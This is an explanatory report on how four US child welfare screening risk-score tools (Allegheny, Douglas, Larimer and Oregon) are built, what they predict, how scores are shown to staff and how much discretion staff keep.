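# How much discretion child welfare screening algorithms leave to staff in Allegheny, Douglas and Larimer counties and in Oregon

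## How reports are screened, and where a score can enter

Child protection agencies in the United States take reports of suspected abuse and neglect, decide which to investigate, and intervene in some of the families they visit. They receive about four million reports a year, concerning roughly a tenth of the country's children, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). Agencies generally call these reports referrals. Staff screen a referral in when they send it for investigation, and screen it out when they close it without one. Since 2016, a few agencies have given these staff a risk score, which a computer calculates from existing government records about the family.

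Four of these tools are useful to compare because the agencies behind them gave staff different amounts of freedom to disagree with the score. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, Colorado, introduced the Douglas County Decision Aide (DCDA). Larimer County, also in Colorado, around Fort Collins, tested a tool of similar design. The state of Oregon had its own tool, the Safety at Screening Tool, which it dropped in 2022.

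### From the phone call to the decision

A referral usually starts with a telephone call. In Douglas County, 79 percent of referrals came by phone, and police and schools each made about a quarter of all referrals (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*). Teachers, doctors and police officers are legally required to report any suspicion of maltreatment. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) point out in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* that these reporters may pass on every hint of trouble because they fear liability, which helps explain the number of referrals. The worker who answers the call records the allegation and the people involved. Agency staff then have to decide whether to send an investigator, often within minutes and without having met the family.

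If staff screen a referral in, an investigator visits the home and speaks with the children, the alleged perpetrators and the person who made the report. The investigator decides whether the evidence supports the allegation and whether to recommend services or, in extreme situations, remove the child. If staff screen the referral out, the agency may still offer a voluntary service or pass the matter to the police. Otherwise nobody contacts the family, who often never learn of the report.

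Agencies nationwide investigate about half of all referrals, but local practice varies widely. Douglas County historically screened out 30 to 40 percent. In the unnamed Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial of a risk score, staff screened out about 70 percent. The periods and populations differ, so the gap does not measure leniency. Still, both counties worked under Colorado law, and local judgment probably explains some of the difference.

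Screening errors in either direction can do serious harm. When staff screen out a report about a child who is being abused, the abuse may continue, and occasionally the child dies. Using data on California investigations from 2014 to 2019, Grimon and Mills calculate that most children confirmed as victims for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. That share is an upper bound on the cases better screening could have caught, because some of the earlier reports may have given the agency no legal grounds to investigate.

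Needless investigations do a different kind of harm. Haim and Vaithianathan describe them as burdensome and often stigmatizing, and as especially troubling when poverty or race draws the attention. An investigation may bring a family help, but Fortune (2023) reported that it may also lead to foster care and eventually to the end of the parents' legal rights. It also takes time that a worker could have spent on another child, and no agency has the staff to visit everyone. A death after a screened-out call brings the agency bad publicity and political pressure, while an unnecessary visit mostly burdens the family, so Haim and Vaithianathan infer that agencies will tend to investigate too much.

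### A call screener with a supervisor, or a team

Allegheny and Oregon gave the screening decision to a call screener and a supervisor. The screener took the report, looked into the family's history and recommended or made the decision. In Allegheny, the screener passed the information gathered to the supervisor, and the AFST added a score to that information when the tool was introduced, according to Route Fifty's *As Child Welfare Agencies Turn to Data Analytics* (2016).

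Colorado's rules require most referrals to go to a group called a RED Team, short for "Read, Evaluate, Direct" (some counties use "Review" instead of "Read"). In Douglas, each team had at least one child protection supervisor and two caseworkers. The members changed daily and came from a pool of about 30 front-line staff and 10 supervisors and managers. Two or three teams met each morning to review the previous day's referrals. They followed a set of semi-structured questions about risk and safety, and they were supposed to look up the family's earlier contacts with the agency and its court records. The unnamed trial county ran three or four teams of about five people each weekday morning. One member would look up a source while another typed the main points into a shared document, and the team talked until everyone agreed.

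In Allegheny, a call screener considers the score individually and has to persuade a supervisor of their view. In a RED Team, colleagues discuss the score along with other information and decide as a group whether to disregard it.

Both arrangements limited staff discretion even before there was a score. Vaithianathan and colleagues report that about 85 percent of Douglas referrals went to a RED Team in the year to April 2017. Of the rest, some failed to meet the conditions for an assessment, some needed an immediate response, and some were what the county called Youth-in-Crisis referrals, which a supervisor decided alone. A team's decision needed its supervisor's approval, and if the team wanted to screen out a child under six, a second supervisor also had to review the decision. No second review was required to screen a young child in, so the county had already tilted the procedure towards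 investigation in the cases it feared most.

State law narrows the choice further. In Colorado, staff must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has never come to the agency's notice, Grimon and Mills explain, and they should not investigate a family with a long record if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect in law. Haim and Vaithianathan studied another large county, in a western state that they leave unnamed, where the law also settles which referrals qualify for a team. One of several conditions has to hold:

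- a child under six, or one with a disability, lives in the home;
- agencies in the state have screened out two or more referrals in the past twelve months;
- they have carried out three or more assessments in the same period;
- an adult in the home has a relevant criminal record;
- the referral meets the criteria for a less formal kind of assessment.

Roughly a quarter of hotline calls there met none of these, and a supervisor disposed of them after consulting a colleague.

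Many agencies also use forms. In the most common set, Structured Decision Making, a worker answers defined questions about the family, and the points added or subtracted for each answer produce a recommended response. The federal Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief written to encourage newer methods, states that such manual tools take time and predict poorly. These tools guided workers' judgment long before any agency tried machine learning. A fair assessment of a risk score therefore considers how it changes discretion that law, supervisors and paperwork already limited.

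### What a score from 1 to 20 is

A predictive risk model uses administrative records to estimate how likely a later event is. Its builders start with old referrals whose outcomes they know. They find the recorded facts that tended to go with the event, such as a string of earlier referrals, and give each fact a weight. When a new referral comes in, the computer applies those weights to the family's records and produces a probability. In the Colorado counties, the event is a child's removal from home within two years.

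Staff work with a score from 1 to 20 rather than the predicted probability itself. To set the scale, the builders rank a large body of past referrals by predicted probability and divide them into twenty equal groups, so the lowest 5 percent score 1 and the highest 5 percent score 20. Each newly referred child gets the score of the group his or her probability falls into. When a referral names several children, the highest score among them becomes the referral's score. Oregon used a coarser scale, from 1 to 4.

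Because the scale is a ranking, a one-point increase does not always mean the same increase in risk. In the trial county, the predicted chance of removal within two years was below 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. Even a child with a score of 20 was therefore slightly more likely than not to stay at home. Scores also depend on the population used to set the cut-offs. Vaithianathan and colleagues set those for Douglas using records from the whole Denver area, and because Douglas families are lower-risk, the county sees more low scores than high ones.

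The Colorado scores are based mainly on the family's history and leave out the substance of the new allegation, but the legal test depends on what the caller has just alleged. This is the best reason for giving staff some discretion, and it also makes their decisions harder to judge by the score.

Before Douglas County's tool went live, Vaithianathan and colleagues calculated scores for referrals that staff had already decided between January 2016 and April 2017. Staff had screened in 46 percent of the children with a score of 1, of whom only 0.3 percent entered placement within two years. They had screened out more than 40 percent of the children with a score of 20, and 27 percent of those were referred again and entered placement within two years. The researchers considered both the share of 1s screened in and the share of 20s screened out excessive. The figures suggest that staff were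 missing something in the records. They don't show how many decisions were wrong at the time, because a child with a 20 may have come to the agency through a call that gave it no power to investigate. But they leave little doubt that staff decisions would often conflict with the scores, so an agency adopting a score had to decide how to handle those conflicts.

### Five choices in the design

That settlement involves more than a rule about who has the last word. Five choices bear on how much discretion a tool leaves.

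1. **Which referrals receive a score.** Staff decide the others as they did before. The AFST, for example, does not cover allegations of physical or sexual abuse, according to Fortune, because Pennsylvania investigates those separately.
2. **Who sees the score.** An agency can show it to the call screener, the supervisor, the whole team or the investigator who later knocks on the door. Allegheny kept it from investigators, the Associated Press (2017) reported.
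3. **When they see it.** A number that arrives before the discussion may steer it, and one that arrives afterwards can only prompt second thoughts. Douglas chose to reveal the score once the team had reached a decision.
4. **Whether the score presets the decision.** A preset decision, or default, stands unless someone with authority changes it, and a decision that departs from it is an override. Allegheny attached defaults to some referrals. Douglas told its staff that no score would mandate a response.
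5. **Who reviews departures.** Douglas had no default, yet it planned for its intake manager and an administrator to look over referrals with high scores that a team wanted to screen out.

The last two choices are easy to confuse. If a manager reviews every high-scoring referral that a worker wants to close, the worker is still formally free to close it, but has to answer questions to do so and would not have to answer any to screen it in. We can therefore learn little about staff discretion from an agency's statement that its tool only "supports" judgment unless we also know what staff must do to disagree with the tool.

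### The four tools and their status in 2026

Allegheny's tool came first. According to *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019), the department asked for proposals in 2014 and chose a team from Auckland University of Technology. Rhema Vaithianathan led that team and later led the work in Colorado. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) entered use in August 2016. In October 2026, the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described it in the present tense as an aid to call screeners and supervisors.

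Oregon began piloting its tool in December 2018. An Associated Press story carried by Medical Xpress (2022) in April 2022 described it as a statewide screening tool inspired by Allegheny's. The state stopped using it later that year after concerns about racial disparities. StateScoop, covering a federal meeting on these models in December 2025, listed Oregon among the states with counties that use them. That is out of date, and it was never quite right, because the tool belonged to the state rather than to counties.

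Douglas County commissioned its model in early 2017 and brought the DCDA into screening in February 2019, at the start of a randomized trial. The developers' project page, Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, dates the project from 2017 to 2021 and doesn't indicate whether the tool is still in use. Brodsky (2026), in *Recognize*, an advocacy report in favour of predictive models, lists Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer among the Colorado counties that have "implemented" them, which could describe a tool in daily use or one that a county has stopped using. For Larimer, the clearest dated evidence is the April 2022 story, in which the county was still testing its tool and had not decided whether to go ahead with it. It is safest to treat the AFST as in use, Oregon's tool as ended, and the status of both Colorado tools in 2026 as unconfirmed.

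### Which county hosted the Colorado trial

The trial by Grimon and Mills, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022, tested what happens when teams may ignore the score. Neither the paper nor the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (AEARCTR-0006311), where economists register experiments in advance, names the county. Brodsky cites the results under a joint heading for the Colorado counties but doesn't say which of them took part.

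The trial county is most likely Larimer, but this is an inference. Grimon and Mills mention Douglas as the site of an earlier, similar tool, which rules it out. They describe the trial county as one of the largest in Colorado, with a mix of urban, suburban and rural areas. Its population is 92 percent white, and its median household income is about 15 percent above the national figure. That description fits Larimer, and the Associated Press found that Larimer was testing a tool within weeks of the trial's end.

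Arapahoe is harder to exclude. It may be the unnamed western county in Haim and Vaithianathan's study, where staff first received scores in December 2021 and 17 percent of the children were Black. That county cannot be the trial county, which had already been using scores for a year by then and where about 4 percent of the children in the sample were Black. But matching Arapahoe to the unnamed county is a guess, and Brodsky does not claim that her list of Colorado counties is complete. This report therefore attributes the trial's findings to "the Colorado trial county", and they are evidence about Larimer only if the inference that Larimer was that county is correct.

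## What each score predicts and which reports get one

The Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills took place in Larimer County, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' April 2024 summary of research on these tools. The county's size and population had suggested the same. Allegheny worked with the same developers and was well placed to know, so the trial's findings can count as evidence about Larimer.

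Allegheny's developers also made the Colorado tools, and Oregon's research staff started from Allegheny's procedure. All of the models predict whether a child will enter foster care within two years, but they draw on different records. Oregon's model and the first version of Allegheny's also predicted a second event, and staff wait between a few seconds and a day for the result. These differences affect discretion because they determine what a worker knows that the score does not already include.

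| | Allegheny, Version 1 | Allegheny, Version 2 | Douglas | Larimer | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use | August 2016 to November 2018 | From late 2018 | From February 2019 | Trial from November 2020 to March 2022 | Pilot from December 2018, dropped in 2022 |
| Event predicted within two years | Removal if screened in; new referral if screened out | Removal | Removal | Removal | Removal if investigated; later investigation if screened out |
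| Main records | Child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, public benefits, behavioural health | Child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health, births | Child welfare, public benefits | Child welfare, limited social services data | Child welfare |
| Method | Probit regression | LASSO regression | LASSO regression | LASSO regression | Machine learning classifier, type not named |
| Scale | 1 to 20 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 20 | Two scores, each 1 to 4 |
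| Current allegation | Not used | Type used | Not used | Not used | Type used |
| Score ready | During screening | During screening | Next day | At the next weekday's team meeting | In about nine seconds |

### Why the models predict removal

An agency that screens referrals wants to prevent serious harm, but its records don't measure harm directly. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2017), in *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, considered several outcomes that Allegheny's model could predict instead. Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment were too rare to model, because the researchers found only 21 children who had died or nearly died this way more than 50 days after a referral. An official finding of maltreatment had little consistent meaning for most referrals where staff had a choice. Removal from the home was common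 enough to model, at about 13 percent of the children whom staff had screened in, and it showed that workers had been worried enough about a child to remove them.

But removal is also a decision by caseworkers and a judge, so a model trained to predict it may pick out the families from whom the system tends to take children, whether or not those children are in the most danger. The developers compared the scores with hospital records to check for this. Among children whose highest placement score was 20, the rate of hospital visits for physical assault was 3.14 percent, compared with 0.18 percent among children who scored 1. The rates for accidental falls were much closer, at 5.25 and 3.79 percent.

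For Version 2, Allegheny County repeated the check and added cancer as a control, since abuse does not cause it. The county concluded that the scores had no strong relationship with cancer. Among non-Black children, however, a high-risk referral was associated with 1.68 times the odds of a later hospital encounter for cancer, slightly more than the 1.60 times for abusive injury. The cancer estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), and there was no such relationship among Black children, but it suggests that high scores may partly reflect how often a family uses the hospital. Using records that the developers had never had, Grimon and Mills later found that higher scores in Larimer were associated with more of the hospital visits that researchers link to maltreatment. The scores carry information about harm, but they probably also reflect other kinds of hardship.

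A second difficulty is that staff had already investigated about half of the children in the data, and the investigation may have changed what happened next. Nobody can observe what would have happened if staff had made the opposite decision. Oregon DHS, the state's human services department, called this the selective label problem in its November 2019 account of the Safety at Screening Tool. It trained one model on reports that staff had investigated and another on reports that they had closed, an approach similar to Allegheny's in Version 1.

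One of Oregon's two scores estimated the chance of removal if staff investigated the report, and the other estimated the chance of a later investigation if they didn't. Neither score estimated how much good an investigation would do, and the other models don't either. A worker who closes a high-scoring referral because they think a visit would achieve nothing is therefore not contradicting the prediction, whether or not their reason is a good one.

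### The score that Allegheny dropped

Allegheny's Version 1 gave every child a placement score and a re-referral score, but showed the call screener only the highest score on the referral. In the county's example, the older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and the younger child scores 7 and 11, so the screener sees 15.

The 15 is the older child's re-referral score. Neither child ranks above 12 for removal, so the 15 mainly means that someone is fairly likely to call about the family again. If the tool had used only the placement scores, the screener would have seen a 12. The screener could not tell from the single number which child or which event it referred to. The rule also treated equal ranks as equally serious, although re-referral was much more common than removal and usually much less serious. About 53 percent of the children whom staff had screened out were referred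 again within two years.

The county dropped the re-referral model for several reasons. A high score could come from a custody dispute or another situation in which people repeatedly call about the same issue. Black children are most over-represented at the referral stage, so a model that predicts future referrals tends to give them higher scores. When the researchers compared the scores with hospital injuries, the re-referral model added nothing to the placement model. Call screeners also often thought that the referrals it ranked highly did not need an investigation. Their disagreement with the score pointed to a fault in what the model predicted, so a departure from a score is not always a human error.

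Oregon kept a second prediction but defined it more narrowly, counting only later reports that staff assigned for investigation. Repeated calls that screeners closed, including some from custody disputes, therefore did not count. This definition also tied the prediction to screeners' past decisions about which reports to investigate. Oregon showed the two scores separately, so a worker could see whether a high score concerned removal or another investigation.

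### From a family's records to a probability

The Allegheny and Colorado models are all forms of regression. A logistic regression, the type used in Colorado, converts the weighted total of a child's recorded facts into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … ))

Here each x is a fact, such as the number of referrals in the past year, and each b is its weight. With hundreds of overlapping facts, an ordinary regression can fit chance patterns in the old data along with real ones. LASSO, a variant of the method, limits the combined size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. In Allegheny's Version 2, it kept 126 of 451 candidate variables. Version 1 used a probit regression, which differs mainly in the curve that converts the total into a probability.

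For the Douglas model, Vaithianathan and colleagues assembled 221,519 child-referrals from greater Denver and Larimer, covering January 2015 to September 2016. Each child on a referral counts separately, so a call about three siblings makes three child-referrals. The researchers trained the model on about 70 percent of the records and tested it on the rest. They started with 501 predictors and removed 41 that related to race. Nearly half of the remaining 460 described the family's use of public benefits, but that share does not show how much weight those predictors carry.

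Larimer's model used a larger set of records, about 500,000 child-referrals from 2010 to 2014, from that county and others in the state. Most of its predictive power came from the household's past involvement with child protection, but 29 percent of the children in the trial had no such family history. The model had much less information about these children, so a low score may have reflected the lack of records more than the safety of the home.

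The usual measure of such a model's performance is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Larimer's AUC was 0.76, so the model would put such a pair in the wrong order about one time in four. An AUC of 0.76 doesn't mean that 76 percent of the model's predictions were correct, or that 76 percent of high-scoring children were in danger.

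Allegheny County reported an overall AUC of 0.76 for Version 2, almost the same as Larimer's, with 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others. Grimon and Mills conclude that Larimer's model was slightly better, but they use an AUC of 0.72 for Allegheny, citing an internal county report from 2019.

Some of Allegheny's earlier figures were too high. In early 2017 the developers tested a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and got an AUC of 0.88 for placement. In the Version 2 tests, a random forest scored only 0.76. Between the two tests, the team discovered that its earlier method could put one sibling in the training data and another in the test data, so the models were partly tested on families they had been trained on. The county acknowledges that this inflated the AUC of the original regression. It probably inflated the random forest's even more, because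 a flexible model can more easily fit the details of individual families.

All three agencies that worked with Vaithianathan's team eventually chose LASSO over more complicated methods. In Douglas, XGBoost, a tree-based method, performed better in testing, but the researchers preferred LASSO because it was easier to deploy and interpret. In Larimer, the deciding factor was running time. The ease of interpretation mostly benefited the people who maintained the models. Larimer's teams knew what kinds of information went into the model, but the screen did not show why a particular child scored high, and the developers had agreed with the county not to disclose which predictors LASSO had kept. Staff could look up nearly all the same records themselves, but they couldn't find out which ones had produced a child's score.

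Oregon's model had more than 180 variables, all from the state's child welfare database. It used only 18 months of history, because the database had opened in August 2011 and the developers wanted the same amount of history for every old report. The score therefore left out older events, such as a removal three years earlier, and screeners who knew of them had to consider them separately.

### Twentieths, tiers and the highest-scoring child

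A score from 1 to 20 shows where a child ranks, so the same score can correspond to different probabilities in different places. In Allegheny's test data for Version 2, about 55 percent of referrals with a score of 20 ended in placement within two years. For the same score in Larimer, the predicted rate was 48 percent.

All the tools give most prominence to the highest score in the household because staff make one decision for the whole family, and a high risk to any child is reason to consider a home visit. Frontline workers in Allegheny also told the developers that the choice of which child to record as the "victim" was somewhat arbitrary and that they had to assess every child anyway. Allegheny's screeners saw only the highest score, while Larimer's teams and Oregon's screeners could also see the separate scores.

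Scoring each referral by its highest-scoring child pushes referral scores upwards. Scores of 18 to 20 cover three of the twenty bands, or 15 percent of child-referrals, but 24 percent of Allegheny's referrals under Version 2 had a maximum score in that range and a child aged 16 or under. An extra child can raise the household's score but never lower it, so large families have more chances to reach a high score. Siblings' scores are usually close, which limits the effect. Allegheny's display did not let workers see all the scores, so they could not tell whether one child or the whole household accounted for the result.

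Oregon used four tiers. It described a 1 as the lowest 10 percent of probabilities, a 2 as below average, a 3 as above average and a 4 as the highest 5 percent. The actual shares varied. In its test of past reports, 15 percent of children received a 1 for removal and 3 percent received a 4. Oregon DHS chose so few tiers partly to restrict how staff could use the scores. It reasoned that on a scale from 1 to 100, a worker might consciously or unconsciously require a score of 40 before worrying about a girl and 50 before worrying about a boy. Four tiers left less room for workers to set their own thresholds, but they also hid real differences between children, since 61 percent fell into the second tier for removal.

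### Oregon's correction for unequal errors

The Allegheny and Colorado models don't use race as an input, but their scores still vary with race because other records differ between racial groups. When Vaithianathan and colleagues tested Allegheny's first model without race, Black children made up 19 percent of the lowest risk class and 51 percent of the highest.

Oregon, by contrast, included race and ethnicity in its list of variables, and its developers adjusted the results afterwards to make the model's error rates similar across groups. A false positive was a child with a high score who did not go on to experience the predicted event, and a false negative was a child with a low score who did. The developers compared each pair of groups on each type of error and divided the smaller rate by the larger, which produced twelve ratios for the four groups. They called the lowest ratio the error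 rate balance. A value of 1 would mean that all groups had identical error rates.

Before the correction, the removal model's balance was 0.43, and the worst disparity was in false positives. Among children who were not removed, 34 percent of those coded NV had received a high score, compared with 15 percent of those coded BL. Oregon DHS does not define these codes, but they most likely stand for Native American and Black children.

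The correction gave each group its own cut-offs between tiers, so two children with the same predicted probability could receive different scores if they belonged to different groups. The developers looked for cut-offs that evened out the errors while staying close to the original ones and keeping most of the model's predictive performance. The balance rose to 0.76, and the share of children whom the removal model classified correctly fell from 81 to 79 percent.

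Accuracy is a poor measure of this tradeoff because only about 7 percent of the children entered foster care. A rule that labelled every child low-risk would have been 93 percent accurate but would have missed every child who was removed. The error rates are more informative. The false positive rate fell from 34 to 27 percent in the NV group and rose to 20 or 21 percent in the other three, so Oregon reduced the inequality partly by wrongly flagging more families in those groups. The false negative rate rose from 24 to 30 percent in the NV group and fell in the others. Overall, the share of children with a removal score of 3 or 4 rose from 21 to 24 percent.

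Oregon's correction also complicated the screener's task. A screener who suspected that the records overstated the risk for Native American families might reasonably have discounted a high score. But Oregon had already raised the threshold for a high score in the group with the most false positives, so the screener could have been making the same adjustment twice. In Douglas, Vaithianathan and colleagues checked that Black and Hispanic children with a given score entered care about as often as other children with that score. The scores therefore predict removal consistently across these groups. If past removals were biased, though, the scores can still reproduce that bias, and Douglas leaves any correction to staff.

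### What staff know that the model does not

The most important difference between the models' inputs is whether they include the current allegation. The two Colorado models do not. Douglas County's model uses 26 other facts about the new referral, such as the number of alleged victims and perpetrators. Larimer County's relies on the allegations in earlier referrals, because the text of a new one never reaches the state servers on which the model runs. In both counties, a team that departs from the score because of a specific and credible new allegation is therefore using information that the score leaves out.

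Version 1 of Allegheny's tool did not use the allegation, and trainers told staff this. According to Allegheny County, screeners had long treated the allegation as a main ground for their decisions, and its absence may have made the score less convincing to them. Version 2 added the type of allegation, with categories such as neglect, caregiver substance abuse and truancy. The county has since introduced Version 3, so these inputs may have changed again. Oregon's model included the type of allegation from the start, along with the type of person who made the report.

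A screener using either of these tools had less reason to adjust a score merely because a report alleged, say, medical neglect, since the model had already given that category the weight the old data supported. But a category is a crude summary of a call. It doesn't distinguish a bruise that a teacher saw this morning from a rumour about last year, or record that the alleged abuser has since left the home. In all four agencies, such details remained the strongest grounds for disagreeing with the score.

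Caseworkers give similar reasons. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) examined verbatim transcripts of their discussions. When their decisions differed from the scores, the workers pointed to the model's heavy reliance on history and particular risk factors, and to its lack of context. That would accurately describe the Colorado models' inputs. But the workers were not necessarily right in each case, since they could also cite "context" to excuse a decision they had already made.

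### Which referrals receive a score, and how soon

Pennsylvania law divides Allegheny's referrals into two classes. Child protective services (CPS) reports allege abuse or severe neglect, and the county must begin an investigation within 24 hours. CPS reports made up 17 percent of all reports in 2015. General protective services (GPS) reports cover less severe allegations, and the screener and supervisor may decide whether to investigate them. The county describes the AFST as an aid for GPS referrals. A score could not change the screening decision on a CPS report, because the county must investigate it.

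The developers used both classes of referral to build the first model. This may explain why Version 2 has variables for physical maltreatment and sexual abuse, even though many such allegations would fall under CPS. The presence of these variables does not mean that screeners consult a score before investigating such allegations.

Oregon's tool scored a wider range of reports, covering every allegation type, including physical and sexual abuse. It left out only children who were already in foster care or other substitute care, who accounted for about 4 percent of incoming reports and had a separate procedure. The calculation took about nine seconds once the screener had entered the details of the call, so the score could be ready before the decision on even an urgent report. Allegheny's tool also runs while the screener is still working on the referral, inside the county's case management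 system, but neither methodology report gives a calculation time.

Douglas cannot produce a score so quickly, because the model can run only after the state's database has matched new referrals to existing records in a nightly batch. The score goes to the RED Team the next day or, for a Youth-in-Crisis referral, to the supervisor handling it. Staff have to act on emergencies without a score. Emergencies usually involve an immediate threat, an alleged serious injury or a child under five, so staff make some of the decisions in which a mistake could do the most harm without the tool. Larimer's teams also had to wait for their scores, which they received at their meeting the next weekday morning.

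In Allegheny, screeners have no choice about whether to investigate a CPS report, so the missing score doesn't affect their discretion. Staff in Douglas still have to judge, before the model has run, whether a referral is urgent enough to need an immediate response.

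## Who sees the score, and at what point

In regular use, all four tools gave staff a score only after they had heard the allegation. The agencies differed in how much thinking they wanted staff to do before seeing the score, and in how much of the score they showed. Allegheny, Douglas and Larimer withheld it from the investigators who visited the families. Oregon's published documents don't cover whether investigators there saw it.

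### Allegheny's screeners and supervisors

Allegheny call screeners rate a family's risk and safety before they see the AFST score. In the procedure the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) described for Version 1, the screener takes the call, collects more information from the reporter and other sources, checks the family's past services in an application called Client View, and then rates risk and safety. After that, the screener generates the score and consults the supervisor. The order was the same in April 2024, according to the department's research summary.

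Staff must produce a score, which takes one click, before they finalize a decision, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The tool does not calculate a score if the county holds only basic details about the people involved, such as age, gender and address. This applied to about 10 percent of incoming referrals in April 2017, and staff decided those as they had before the tool was introduced.

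Screeners departed from the official order in late 2017, when the hotline was short of staff and calls were increasing. They began sorting referrals into three piles by apparent seriousness before completing the usual review or running the AFST. Some referrals in the "likely not serious" pile later received high scores, occasionally after a week or two. Frontline managers had not reported the problem, and the county admits that it was lucky to notice. It now tracks how long each referral waits for a score and for a decision.

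The score arrives after the screener has searched the records, so it rarely prompts another search. In a survey for the county's process evaluation, more than 60 percent of screeners said they rarely or never looked further when the score was high. Most explained that they had already searched or that the score used the same data. A high score was therefore more likely to change how screeners weighed what they had found than to make them search again.

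Under Version 1, the screen showed a number, a picture of a thermometer and one of four labels: low, medium, high or mandatory screen-in. The mandatory label depended on the placement score alone, while the number could also come from the re-referral model. Two referrals could therefore both show a 19 when only one had the mandatory label. In the survey, 44 percent of screeners found the thermometer at least somewhat helpful, 19 percent found it of little or no help, and the rest had no opinion.

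Version 2 replaced the thermometer with a horizontal bar that runs from green at 1 to red at 20, but screeners see the bar for only some referrals. Allegheny County put the share at 72 percent in 2019. The other 28 percent meet the conditions for a high-risk or low-risk protocol, which presets the decision, and the screen shows a message instead of the number. The high-risk message states that the referral is high-risk and involves children under 16, although the written rule at the time also covered 16-year-olds. The low-risk message gives the corresponding facts and recommends screening the referral out.

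A screener who knows the rules can work out the range of scores behind each message. The high-risk alert means a score of 18, 19 or 20. The low-risk message meant 1 to 10 in 2019 and 1 to 12 by 2024, after the county changed the rule. But a screener who wants to argue against a high-risk alert cannot tell whether the score is 18 or 20. The county does not explain why it hides the number. It describes only the call screener's display and does not state whether the supervisor, who decides on any exception, can see the score.

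### How Douglas County chose its timing

Douglas County tried different timings with its staff before choosing one. About three months before the tool went live, Vaithianathan and colleagues set up a mock RED Team process for caseworkers, supervisors and the county's leadership. Participants worked through recent calls that the researchers had scored retrospectively. The real team's decision had matched the score in some of these cases but not in others. Participants made a decision without the score, then saw it and discussed whether to change their minds. Afterwards they learned what the real team had decided and what had happened in the case over the following months.

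Staff strongly agreed that the scores helped them look beyond the details of the allegation and consider the family's history. Several times, participants pointed out how their thinking would have been different without the score. The exercise provided little evidence about timing, though, because participants saw the score only after deciding and could not compare that with seeing it first. They also gave their opinions to the tool's developers, after learning how the cases had turned out.

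There were reasonable arguments for showing the team the score first or last. Seeing it first might save time and make the team less prone to confirmation bias, since a team that has just agreed to close a referral may look for reasons to dismiss a high score. But a team that saw it last would have to think the case through for itself. A particular worry was that a team shown a high score at the start would simply screen the referral in. A low score could also tempt a team to stop thinking, leaving the child to bear the risk.

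To decide between the two, the county ran a four-week trial on live referrals before the formal launch. In the first phase, RED Teams saw the score before they discussed the allegation and the family's history. At the end of the first week, a focus group discussed the experience of knowing the score in advance and gave opinions on the display. In the second phase, the teams were told not to get the score until they had discussed the case and reached a preliminary decision. The published schedule places the second week in both phases, so the date of the switch is unclear.

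The county chose to show a RED Team the score only after the team had worked as usual and reached a decision. The team could still change its decision before recording the outcome.

Vaithianathan and colleagues give no figures on how decisions or meeting times differed between the two phases. Such a comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the teams were more used to the tool by the second phase. The choice seems to have been based on staff feedback and the county's wish to disrupt its existing process as little as possible.

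Of the four designs, this one best protects the staff's first judgment from the score. It also makes the score easier to ignore. If the score conflicts with the team's decision, members can follow it only by reversing what they have just agreed on in front of one another, which people are often reluctant to do. The county's plan to have managers review high-scoring referrals that a team wanted to close may have offset some of this reluctance.

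Douglas County's methodology report does not specify whether the supervisor handling a Youth-in-Crisis referral must make a preliminary decision before looking at the score. The report's text describes the display only as a score from 1 to 20, so it is unclear whether Douglas teams see a separate score for each child or a probability of removal.

### Larimer's scores, read aloud

Larimer's teams heard the score earlier. According to Grimon and Mills, the team at each meeting first listened to the full narrative of the call. One member, usually the supervisor, then looked up the referral in the tool and read out the scores, which the note-keeper usually wrote down. The team then deliberated until everyone agreed.

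This order falls between the two that Douglas tried. Each member had heard the allegation without the score and could form a first impression, but nobody had yet argued for a decision, so nobody had to retract a position to follow the score. However, the team knew the score throughout its discussion, and the score may have carried some extra authority because the supervisor usually read it out. Before the trial, the workers had trained on examples in which the score alone would have led them to the wrong decision.

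Managers encouraged the teams to consult the tool but did not require it, and workers faced no professional consequences if they skipped it. The teams' notes include the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where one was available. The true rate of use was probably higher, since a team could look at a score and forget to write it down. The notes included low scores about as often as high ones, so note-keepers do not seem to have recorded only the high scores.

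Besides the children's scores, the screen showed the predicted chance of removal in its bottom-left corner, for example 14 percent for a score of 15. The teams appear to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score. Grimon and Mills report that workers knew the chance of removal did not rise evenly with the score. Still, "15 out of 20" sounds a good deal worse than a 14 percent chance.

### Oregon's compulsory look

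Oregon's screeners saw the scores once they had entered a report, including the allegations and the people involved, into OR-Kids, the state's child welfare database. The scores appeared in the same system and required no extra data entry. Each child had two scores from 1 to 4, and the screen also showed "Report Scores", the highest score of each type among all the children. According to Oregon DHS, screeners then had to affirm that they had reviewed the scores before deciding whether to investigate. This step could not ensure that they thought about the scores, and it did not require them to agree.

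The names of the two scores may have caused confusion. Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief* calls them "Placement" and "Assignment". The Assignment score forecast how likely a later investigation was if staff closed the present report. But in Oregon, to assign a report means to send it for investigation, so a screener could easily have taken a 4 for Assignment as advice to investigate the present report.

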